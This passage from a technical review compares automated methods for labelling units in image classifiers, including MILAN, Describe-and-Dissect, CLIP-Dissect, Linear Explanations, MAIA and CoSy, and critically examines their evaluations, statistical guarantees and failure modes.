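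Hernandez and colleagues also repeated Mu and Andreas's cut-and-paste attack on a unit whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles. They pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the network classified the image as "amphibian". That ImageNet class consists of amphibious vehicles, so the classification was nearly right, but Hernandez and colleagues took it to mean the animal and considered it a bizarre mistake. The example is therefore weak evidence that the network confuses animals with vehicles.

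### Searching for face units in models trained on blurred faces

The second application was an audit of 12 classifiers that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether these classifiers still had units for faces. They used MILAN to describe a selection of units in the 12 classifiers and in their counterparts trained on the ordinary images. They then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the top-activating images of each matching unit.

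They found 213 face units in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred images. Several of those 142 seemed to respond mostly to women's faces or mostly to Asian faces.

MILAN was used here to find candidate face units, which people then confirmed. This guards against false matches but not missed units, because nobody inspected the units that MILAN described in other ways. If MILAN misses more face units in the blurred models than in the ordinary ones, the true difference is smaller than a third. The top images are good evidence that a unit trained on blurred faces can respond to clear ones, but poor evidence that it responds less to men's faces. Testing that would require comparing its responses to many photographs of men and women.

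### Removing units that respond to written words

For the third application, Hernandez and colleagues built a dataset with a misleading cue. It had ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, and half of these images had the class name written in the top-left corner. In the test images, the written name was random and usually wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on this dataset reached 69.9% accuracy on test images without the misleading text and 58.8% with it.

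MILAN gave 300 of the 1,024 units examined a description containing "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed these units one after another, starting with those whose individual removal did the least harm on ordinary validation images. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 percentage points. When they applied the same ordering to all units, regardless of description, the improvement was less than 1%.

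This is better evidence for the descriptions than the other two applications, because removing units described with the word "text" helped, and the comparison rules out the ordering as the explanation. But the gain closes less than half of the 11-point gap. Choosing to remove 13 units also depended on the misleading test images, which an engineer would not normally have. A rule based on validation images alone would have stopped after 8 removals, for a gain of 3.1 points. The experiment also supports the 300 descriptions only as a group. Any one of the units could respond to other things as well, or not to text at all.

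### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues argue that MILAN often does poorly on networks unlike those in its training data, because it learned to write descriptions from a fairly small dataset. Describe-and-Dissect needs no training. For each unit, it has four stages:

1. Software finds the most active regions of the top-activating images, crops them, and adds the crops to the probing dataset.
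2. BLIP, an image-to-text model, writes a caption for each of the whole images and crops that activate the unit most.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, shortens the captions and proposes five labels of one to five words that cover what most of them have in common.
4. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates ten images for each of the five candidates, and the unit's responses to them help to decide which candidate wins.

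The crops keep BLIP from describing parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the unit. Bai and colleagues also use the whole images, because crops can lose the context. For a unit in the first block of a ResNet-50, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested something aquatic. They count this as an improvement, but "blue" could be the more accurate label, because a unit that early takes input from only a small patch of the image at each position.

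The language model is used to find what the captions have in common. Without it, the method labelled a unit that responds to the colour orange "pile of oranges", which described only one of the unit's images.

To choose among the candidates, the method ranks all 50 generated images by activation, with the strongest at rank 1. For each candidate, it averages the squared ranks of the five best images. The candidate with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. A candidate's final score is its points times the average CLIP similarity between its generated images and the original top images. For example, if "swimming sharks" comes first with a similarity of 0.6 and "ocean scenes" comes second with 0.7, their scores are 2.4 and 2.1, so the label is "swimming sharks".

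Generated images can separate a concept from the things that usually appear with it. If all the top images show sharks in blue water, pictures of blue water without sharks can show whether the unit responds to the sharks or the water. But the method chooses from only five candidate labels, all based on captions of the same top images, and it picks one even if none is accurate. The similarity term also favours candidates that resemble the original images. In a test on 200 units, labels chosen this way received an average human rating of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for always taking the first candidate.

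Describe-and-Dissect takes about 39 seconds per unit on one graphics processor, or 22 hours for the 2,048 channels at the end of ResNet-50's last block. Because it converts images into text early, Bai and colleagues expect it to miss purely visual features such as contrast. It gave the label "patterned items" to one unit that seemed to have no single theme.

### Ratings and other tests of Describe-and-Dissect

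The main evaluation used workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw the ten images with the highest activation for a unit, rated four labels from 1 to 5 according to how well they described most of the images, and picked the best one. The units came from four layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places:

| Method | Rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
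|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |

The workers clearly preferred the labels from Describe-and-Dissect as summaries of these images. Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the 3,000 responses because the label the worker chose as best was not among those the same worker had rated highest. They also picked the ten images by average activation, as Describe-and-Dissect does, and they acknowledge that picking by maximum activation would probably have been fairer to MILAN. They advise treating such comparisons with caution.

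Like Bykov and colleagues, Bai and colleagues tested labels on output neurons. They used a model that compares the meanings of texts to measure how similar each label was to the neuron's class name. Across the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.46 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.28 for MILAN. Replacing BLIP's captions with single words from a list of 20,000 lowered Describe-and-Dissect's average only to 0.45. Free captions therefore add little for these neurons, where the right answer is usually the name of an object. Bai and colleagues report that free captions matter more in the middle layers, but they support this only with examples.

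Bai and colleagues also tested whether the labels could help someone find a useful unit. For each class in three other image datasets, they took the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and used its activation to pick out images of that class. The average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74 for Describe-and-Dissect and between 0.59 and 0.65 for MILAN. This test is more informative about the labels than the ratings are, because it includes images that activate the unit weakly or not at all. It still does not show that a label is complete, since a unit can rank one class highly and also respond to many others.

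Bai and colleagues also labeled the units of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover. In its last block, 42% of the units had labels about fishing. Removing all of these units did not change the accuracy for any class. Another 30% had labels about pink or purple, and removing those cut the average accuracy from 95% to 24% and the accuracy for six classes to zero. They conclude that the network relies on pink and purple as a spurious cue.

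The experiment shows that the pink and purple units matter, but not that they matter because of those colours. Removing a random 30% of the block might have done similar damage, and Bai and colleagues do not report trying it here. The probing dataset mixed satellite images with ordinary photographs from ImageNet and Broden, so the fishing units may respond to fishing scenes in the photographs and hardly at all to satellite images. In that case, the label could be correct for the probing dataset but useless for understanding how the model classifies satellite images.

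### What the strongest responses leave out

MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect both caption only the images that activate a unit most, and the people who judge the captions see the same images or very similar ones. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs, but most strongly to spaniels. All its top images show spaniels, so MILAN and the annotator both write "spaniels", and a rater strongly agrees with the label. But the label wrongly implies that the unit doesn't respond to other breeds. The rater would also miss a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets.

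A method and a person can therefore agree on a label and both be wrong for the same reason. More annotators or a better captioning model would not help, because the missing evidence is in images that none of them receive. Bai and colleagues themselves write that a unit labelled "car" should activate on all kinds of cars, which ten top images cannot establish. They also write that all existing methods look only at the top activations, but Clustered Compositional Explanations had already labelled the weaker activation ranges in 2023. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests a different remedy by also giving contrasting examples to the model that writes the label.

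Both methods have done worse in tests that use other images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) generated new images from MILAN's labels. The units responded to these little more than to ordinary photographs, partly because labels such as "white areas" are hard to turn into pictures. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on four ResNets, and Describe-and-Dissect did not beat CLIP-Dissect on any of them. Oikarinen and colleagues had people check images from the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the units' responses, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, although Bai and colleagues' raters had placed CLIP-Dissect well behind Describe-and-Dissect.

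## CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations: choosing labels with an image–text model

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to choose, from a long list of words, the one that best fits the images that activate a unit. It is older and simpler than Describe-and-Dissect, which writes descriptions instead of choosing from a list. Linear Explanations, a later method from the same researchers, uses an image–text model to describe a unit with several weighted concepts instead of one word.

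### How CLIP-Dissect picks a word

Oikarinen and Weng usually probed a network with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, sometimes adding Broden, and used the 20,000 most common English words as candidate labels. The score for each word and image is the inner product of the lists of numbers CLIP produces for them. The scores form a matrix P with one row per image and one column per word, so each column is a rough concept vector. A unit's label is the word whose column best matches the unit's activation vector on the same images.

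The result depends heavily on how one measures the match. Cosine similarity, a simple comparison of the two vectors, found the right class for only 16% of ImageNet output neurons. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. They preferred a function called SoftWPMI, which is related to the formula in MILAN but needs no training:

score(t) = Σ log(1 + q(x)·(p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

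The sum runs over all probing images. The probability p(t | x) measures how well word t fits image x compared with the other words on the list. It is computed by rescaling the image's row of P so that the probabilities of all the words add up to 1. The weight q(x) is the assumed chance that image x is a true example of what the unit responds to. It falls steadily from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. The last term, with λ set to 1, lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer.

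In an invented example with three images and two words, only the first two images count as top images:

| Image | Activation | q | Probability of "zebra" | Probability of "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 9 | 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| striped shirt | 8 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| striped awning | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For "zebra", the numbers inside the logarithms are 1 − 0.998 × 0.4 = 0.60 for the zebra and 1 − 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.13 for the shirt, and their product is 0.076. For "stripes", the numbers are 0.40 and 0.90, and their product is 0.36. If the averages over the layer are 0.05 for "zebra" and 0.20 for "stripes", the scores are log(0.076/0.05) = 0.42 and log(0.36/0.20) = 0.59. The label is then "stripes", which has the higher score.

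The awning also has stripes but does not activate the unit. This is evidence against "stripes", but it does not affect the score because the awning's q is 0. Weights just below 1 keep one odd image from ruling out a word. If q were exactly 1, a single top image with a probability near zero could do so. With q = 0.97, the number inside the logarithm cannot fall below 0.03.

### The test on output neurons

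Oikarinen and Weng also tested their labels on output neurons. When the list consisted of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect chose the right one for 95% of a ResNet-50's output neurons. The list of 20,000 common words does not always include the exact class name, so for that list they measured how similar each label was in meaning to the class name. The average similarity was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.30 for Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of the network in four minutes, while MILAN took almost an hour and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

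CLIP-Dissect even worked with unsuitable images. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, contains no dogs or birds. Using it as the probing dataset, CLIP-Dissect still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Oikarinen and Weng present this as a strength, and no method that relies on annotated images could do it. But it also means that CLIP-Dissect can choose a word for something that appears in none of the images, based only on what CLIP associates with that word.

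Success on output neurons may not carry over to hidden units, for several reasons. Training pushes each output neuron to match one class, so a correct label exists, and in the 95% test it was on the list of candidate labels. CLIP is also good at recognising ImageNet's classes. The validation set has only 50 images of each class, so the top 100 images can include every image that should activate the neuron. A hidden unit may respond to several things, to a pattern without a common name, or more weakly to thousands of images outside the top 100.

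Oikarinen and Weng found some of these problems themselves. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron that probably responds to blue "underwater" and one that probably responds to stripes "zebra". It also missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. When the researchers sampled images from a wider range for some of the most interpretable neurons, the labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them. Mechanical Turk workers rated how well the labels matched the top ten images, giving them an average of 3.57 out of 5. Words picked at random from the list averaged 2.61, less than a point lower.

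Another of their experiments is more informative about hidden units. For each image, they found the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's answer, and guessed the answer from that neuron's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The labels therefore contain information about what the neurons do, but a neuron can contribute to a class without being closely related to the class name, so the test cannot measure how many labels are correct.

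### Linear Explanations: a weighted sum of concepts

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much the strongest activations matter by setting each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recording how accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. The 100 most activating images, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of a channel's total effect, and the 15 that MILAN uses accounted for 0.26%. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%. The top 100 images each matter about eight times as much as the average image, but there are too few of them to represent most of what a unit does.

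Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This formula gives a predicted response for every image. If an image has a 0.9 probability of showing a dog and a 0.1 probability of showing a cat, the predicted response is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9. The formula does not require a cut-off for what counts as a strong response, and it can describe a polysemantic unit that responds more to one concept than to another.

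The probabilities can come from the dataset's own class labels or from SigLIP. CLIP-Dissect's probabilities are unsuitable here because they add up to 1, so a higher probability for "dog" means a lower one for "grass", even if the photograph shows both. SigLIP's training treats each pair of image and text separately. Oikarinen and Weng convert its similarity score s into a probability with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + a·b))

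and choose the constants a and b so that the probabilities agree as well as possible with ImageNet's class labels and with broader categories from WordNet.

Linear Explanations fits the label for each unit on 70% of the probing images. A regression first weights the concepts to minimise the squared error over the whole activation range, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A greedy search then builds a short label. At each step, it tries adding each of the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the best one. It stops at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation on another 10% of the images by more than 0.02. The remaining 20% are for testing. Labels for units near the end of ResNet-50 had 4.7 concepts on average.

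The extra concepts help describe neuron 136 in that layer, which responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Linear Explanations found both groups, while the methods that rely on the strongest activations found only the snow-related objects.

### Simulation with SigLIP

To test a label, Oikarinen and Weng simulated the unit. A second, different SigLIP model estimated the probability of each concept in the label for the 10,000 test images, and the weighted sum gave the predicted responses. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the real ones, a measure that passes the sanity tests for label scores. The average scores were:

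| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations (class labels) | Linear Explanations (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Much of Linear Explanations' lead comes from using several concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues limited it to one concept on ResNet-50, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Human raters later ranked these two methods in the same order.

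Another part comes from using similar models to write and test the labels. When Oikarinen and Weng repeated the simulation on ResNet-50 with a CLIP model as the simulator, the score for the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 0.19 to 0.17. Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead shrank by about a third.

The standard list of 8,438 concepts combines class names, Broden's labels and common nouns. Replacing it with the 20,000 common English words lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.36, perhaps because the longer list is noisier and lacks some precise class names.

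Even the best scores are low. A correlation of 0.38 means the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in a unit's responses. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a unit's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect simulation would score 1 on this test, and always using the unit's average activation would score 0. Linear Explanations scored 0.07, and the earlier methods scored at most 0.02. A score of 0.07 means the simulated activations disturbed the network 93% as much as the average did.

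Linear Explanations suggests that many neurons have no short description, though the labels or the simulator could also be causing the low scores. The results for transformers partly support this, because some neurons in ViT-B/16 had correlations above 0.9, which would be impossible with a simulator that was bad at everything. Scores were lower in the early layers of ResNet-50, between 0.22 and 0.27, probably because the simulator evaluates whole images and cannot predict activations at particular positions.

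The choice of test affects which method looks best. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* compared the methods on two ResNets and two sets of SAE latents. Linear Explanations had the highest correlation in the SigLIP simulation, at 0.28 compared with 0.24 for CLIP-Dissect. But when a text-to-image model generated images from the labels, the units responded about equally to both methods' images. The difference between the tests is not surprising, since Linear Explanations fits the whole activation range and CLIP-Dissect fits only the top of it.

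### Words for directions

The same approach can label directions that match no single neuron, such as concept activation vectors. In the original method for finding these vectors, a researcher collects images with and without a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. This direction already has a name because the researcher chose the concept, but other methods discover directions automatically and leave them unnamed. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to name those directions.

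The method first scores each position in an image by the direction's activation there. It selects the 100 images with the highest average score and crops each one to the area that influences its highest-scoring position. SoftWPMI then ranks the 20,000 words by how well they fit the crops. The best words are often near-synonyms, such as "sail" and "yacht", so the method also averages their CLIP text embeddings and returns the word closest to the average.

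Schmalwasser and colleagues first tested the method on directions with known meanings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it chose suitable words for nine of the ten directions. For the frog direction, it ranked "mating" first and "frog" fifth. On handwritten digits, it also failed once, ranking "makefile" first for the digit one. These directions came from the last convolutional layer and each stood for one class, so the test has the same weakness as the one on output neurons.

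For early layers, the crops seem to matter more. One direction got the label "underwater" from whole images and "blue" from crops. In a network trained only on dark cats and light dogs, the direction that most influenced the answer "cat" got "nightlife" from whole images and "darkness" from crops. Another network had a direction that seemed to respond to white, but its top words included "inbox" and "incorporate". Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's limitations. They judged these early-layer labels by looking at examples, so it is unclear how often cropping helps.

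### Errors inherited from the image–text model

CLIP's score for a word can depend on what usually surrounds the thing it names in photographs. For example, *SAGE* (2025) notes that CLIP may associate "landbird" with land instead of the bird if most training images of landbirds have land in the background. A unit that responds to woodland could then get the label "landbird". Social stereotypes can enter labels in the same way. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites earlier findings that CLIP models reproduce human biases about gender, race, age and occupation. A unit that responds to women in white coats might therefore get the label "nurse".

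A wrong label can also win when CLIP has made no mistake. If nearly all of a unit's top images show a spider in its web, "spider" fits them as well as "spider web" does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* found an SAE latent of this kind, which other methods labelled "spider" although pictures of spiders did not activate it strongly. Its remedy is to pair each top image with a very similar image that activates the unit less than average. It then removes what the two have in common:

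v = u − γ(u·w)w

Here u and w are CLIP's lists of numbers for the top image and its partner, each scaled to length one, and γ sets how much to remove. The partner images for the spider latent showed insects and spiders without webs, so removing the overlap left "spider web" as the best label.

Removing too much causes new errors. The partner images for an elephant latent showed other animals from the same habitat, and with γ = 1 the latent's label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "elephant". Full removal also did badly on photographs of skin lesions, where the top images and their partners had almost the same CLIP embeddings.

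Simulation may not reveal an error that the labelling model and the simulator share. Oikarinen and Weng give this as a reason to use different models for labelling and simulation. But both of their models were versions of SigLIP, and the CLIP model in their second test had also learned from images with text. If all three models associate landbirds with land, the wrong label will still predict the woodland unit's responses well.

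### The best of thousands of words

Even with a perfect image–text model, a word could score highest by chance. If a unit's responses to 100 images are random, their correlation with any one unrelated concept vector will usually lie within about 0.2 of zero. But the highest correlation across 20,000 independently varying concept vectors will be around 0.4, which is above the average score of Linear Explanations on ResNet-50. With 50,000 images, the highest correlation will be only about 0.02. These figures are rough, because words with similar meanings reduce the number of independent comparisons, while very rare concepts can produce larger correlations by chance.

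Meloux and colleagues propose a general test against such flukes. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 99 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Each random network gets its own search through the whole list, so the comparison accounts for how well the best word can fit by chance. A low p-value shows that the label fits better than a random network's labels would, but another word could still fit better.

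Linear Explanations uses a different safeguard. It scores explanations on test images that were not used in the search, so luck in the search cannot inflate the score. But this score also gives no information about the rejected words.

### The generalization gap

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far chance can distort the choice of a label. They start by treating labelling as the reverse of training, since it means searching for a human concept that fits part of a network rather than a network that fits human labels. In both cases, the chosen concept or network may fit the available images better than it fits new ones.

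A concept's measured score is its similarity to the unit on the probing dataset, and its true score is the similarity over all the images the dataset could have contained. The generalization gap is the largest amount by which the measured score exceeds the true score for any concept on the list. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within r of its true score, so the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below that of the best label on the list. The factor of 2 is needed because the chosen label's measured score could be too high by r while the best label's is too low by r.

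The size of r depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, both being either present or absent. For accuracy,

r = √( log(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of images. With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.012. A list of only 1,000 concepts would lower it to 0.010, so long lists cost little. Having only 1,000 images would raise it to 0.082.

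Accuracy has the smallest r of the measures they analyse, but it is a poor way to judge labels for rare concepts. If a unit is strongly active on 5% of images, a label that never applies is 95% accurate. The more informative measures have weaker guarantees. For AUC, where the positives are the images that contain the concept, the formula replaces n with ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of positives. A class with 50 images among 50,000 then has an r of 0.37, which is too large to be useful. For IoU, n includes only images that strongly activate the unit or contain the concept. If 2,500 images strongly activate the unit, including all 50 that contain the concept, the IoU is 0.02 but r is 0.05. The bound is therefore weakest for the specific labels that researchers often want most, such as dog breeds.

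These are worst-case figures, and Yan and colleagues also measured typical errors. In artificial data, the errors shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, as the theory predicts. For a concept that appears in one of every 1,000 images, AUC and precision were much less reliable than recall and IoU. (Their paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round.) On real ImageNet images, AUC was much more reliable for output neurons, probably because these neurons separate their classes well.

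### How often the label changes

A label can also change with the choice of images. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 neuron with more and more images, its label went from "merchandising" to "slogan" and then settled on "signage". To measure this, they resampled the probing dataset 100 times. Each new dataset had the original size, but they drew its images at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They labelled the unit on each dataset and counted the results:

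| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the most common label | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Network Dissection: share of runs with the most common label | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

On two of the three networks, CLIP-Dissect chose its most common label only about half the time. A switch from "sail" to "yacht" would count as much as one from "sail" to "makefile", so some of these changes in label are harmless.

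Stability is not evidence of accuracy either, because a method can return the same poor label every time. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, but in the SigLIP simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues, its labels for that model had an average correlation of only 0.03. The two groups adapted the method to the transformer in different ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, adds the most common labels to the set until they cover 95 of the 100 runs. It increased CLIP-Dissect's running time by only about 30% in one test, because the networks need to process the images only once. Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the correct label, which assumes that the correct label is on the list and its true score is higher than every other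 label's by some margin.

The margin is hard to achieve on a list of 20,000 words that includes both "yacht" and "yachts". By their formula for accuracy, a margin of 0.01 would require about 270,000 images to keep the chance of a wrong choice in a single run below 5%. Polysemantic units may have no single correct label. The derivation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images, so an unrepresentative dataset would affect every run.

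### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound compares the chosen label only with other labels on the list, and the best of them may still be a bad description. It also holds only if the probing images are a random sample of the images the label is meant to cover, so a bound calculated on ImageNet does not apply to satellite photographs.

Yan and colleagues' theory also doesn't fully cover CLIP-Dissect or Linear Explanations. It assumes a finite list of concepts and a measure between 0 and 1, but the weighted sums in Linear Explanations form an infinite set, and CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI scores are not limited to that range. Yan and colleagues give no formula for the error of correlation or of WPMI, the simpler form of SoftWPMI. In their experiments, though, the errors of most measures without a formula also shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images.

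Using more images does not correct the image–text model's errors either. The theory defines a concept as whatever function supplies the concept vector, so when that function is CLIP, the guarantee applies to CLIP's scores for a word, not to whether the thing is in the image. Yan and colleagues warn of a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that responds to markings specific to one hospital. If the image–text model also gave X-rays with those markings high scores for "lung opacity", that label could be chosen in all 100 runs, and a larger probing dataset would only make the wrong label more stable.

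## MAIA, CoSy and LINE: testing a label on generated images

If "spider web" is the right label for a unit, new pictures of spider webs should activate it. A text-to-image model can generate these pictures from the label alone, which avoids searching a dataset for webs or relying on CLIP to find them. It can also generate things that photographs seldom show, such as a horse with antelope horns. Describe-and-Dissect uses generated images only to choose among its five candidate labels. MAIA and LINE use them to search for labels, and CoSy uses them to score labels from any method.

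### MAIA: a language model that runs experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, in which a language model plans and runs its own experiments on a unit. The model is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images as well as text. It receives a task, such as describing one neuron, and writes short Python programs that can:

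- look up the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most
- generate images from text prompts with Stable Diffusion
- edit an image according to a written instruction
- measure the unit's response to any image and highlight the most active region
- have another copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the earlier experiments, describe the images.

MAIA often begins with the top-activating images. If several show a bow tie, it can generate a bow tie on a dog and another on a child to see whether the wearer matters. It can then replace the tie with a plain shirt to see whether the response falls. It revises its hypothesis after each experiment and finishes with a detailed description and a short label.

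Nobody knows the correct description of a hidden neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons with known rules. Each is an object detector that detects a concept given in words and outputs its confidence that the concept is present. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. The rest respond to one concept only when another is also present, such as a dog with a leash.

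Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each synthetic neuron's true rule beside descriptions from two methods and chose the closer description. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time. Human experts with the same tools as MAIA described a quarter of the neurons, and the workers preferred their descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. The workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time, which is best read as a tie because the comparison covered only about 21 neurons. These percentages measure how often one description was closer to the rule than another, not how many descriptions were right. Real neurons may also be harder to describe, since every synthetic neuron has a rule that fits in a few words.

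### Predicting responses to new images

For real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested how well the labels predicted responses to new images. They took 100 units each from a ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO and CLIP's ResNet-50. For each label from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images, for a pool of 42 prompts per unit. Given one label at a time, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. DALL-E 3, a more capable image generator than the one MAIA used, generated the images.

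In all three networks, the images chosen to fit MAIA's labels activated the units more strongly than those chosen to fit MILAN's, and often about as strongly as those chosen to fit the experts' labels.

Pooling the prompts can expose an incomplete label. Suppose a unit responds to both trains and dogs, but MILAN's label is only "trains". Another method's prompt about dogs may be among the worst fits for "trains", and the unit will then respond strongly to an image that should have left it inactive. This works only if one of the other labels mentions dogs.

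MAIA's experiments also helped to repair a classifier of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed tended to appear against one kind of background, and the test images changed the pairings. The original classifier reached an accuracy of 73.1% on them. Rott Shaham and colleagues selected 50 informative neurons from its last layer, and MAIA experimented on each to find those that responded to a breed whatever the background. They then trained a new final step on MAIA's choice of neurons and compared it with other choices:

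| Neurons used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from top-activating images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

GPT-4V did much worse when it had only the top-activating images, so the experiments probably account for most of MAIA's advantage. This is good evidence that generated images can provide useful information about a neuron, though the task was to pick neurons rather than describe them fully.

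### When the image tools fail

MAIA did worse when it could use only top-activating images or only generated ones, and better when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion was unreliable with prompts such as "a flagpole without a flag", and the editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture. If the flag is still there, a strong response can't show whether the unit needs the flag. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore prompted MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them. They also found that MAIA was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from too few images, and that a person still had to check its work.

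Some of these problems are specific to the models of 2023. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools with newer language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MAIA is also still in use. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA agent labels SAE latents and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds of experiments.

### CoSy: a score for any label

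A label's result in MAIA's predictive test depends on which other labels contributed prompts, which makes it hard to compare results between papers. Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy (Concept Synthesis) to score each label separately. It has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), draws a set of images from the label, typically 50. For networks trained on ImageNet, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
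2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset on which it was trained.
3. Two measures compare the unit's responses to the generated images with its responses to the controls.

One measure is AUC, with the generated images as the positives. The other is the mean activation difference:

mean activation difference = (average for generated images − average for controls) / standard deviation of controls

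Suppose five control images have responses of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, and two generated images have responses of 3 and 5. Each generated image has a higher response than four of the five controls, so the AUC is 8/10, or 0.8. The generated images average 4, the controls average 2, and the standard deviation of the controls is 2.35, so the mean activation difference is (4 − 2)/2.35, or 0.85. If the generated images had responses of 7 and 9 instead, the AUC would reach its maximum of 1. The mean activation difference would be 2.56 and would keep growing with stronger responses.

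Kopf and colleagues first checked whether networks respond to generated images as they do to photographs. They took 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers and compared their responses to generated and real images of each neuron's class. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to the generated images, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes.

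They then scored correct and random class names for 50 output neurons in each network. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and the random names had averages between 0.44 and 0.49. The mean activation difference was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the correct names and close to zero for the random ones.

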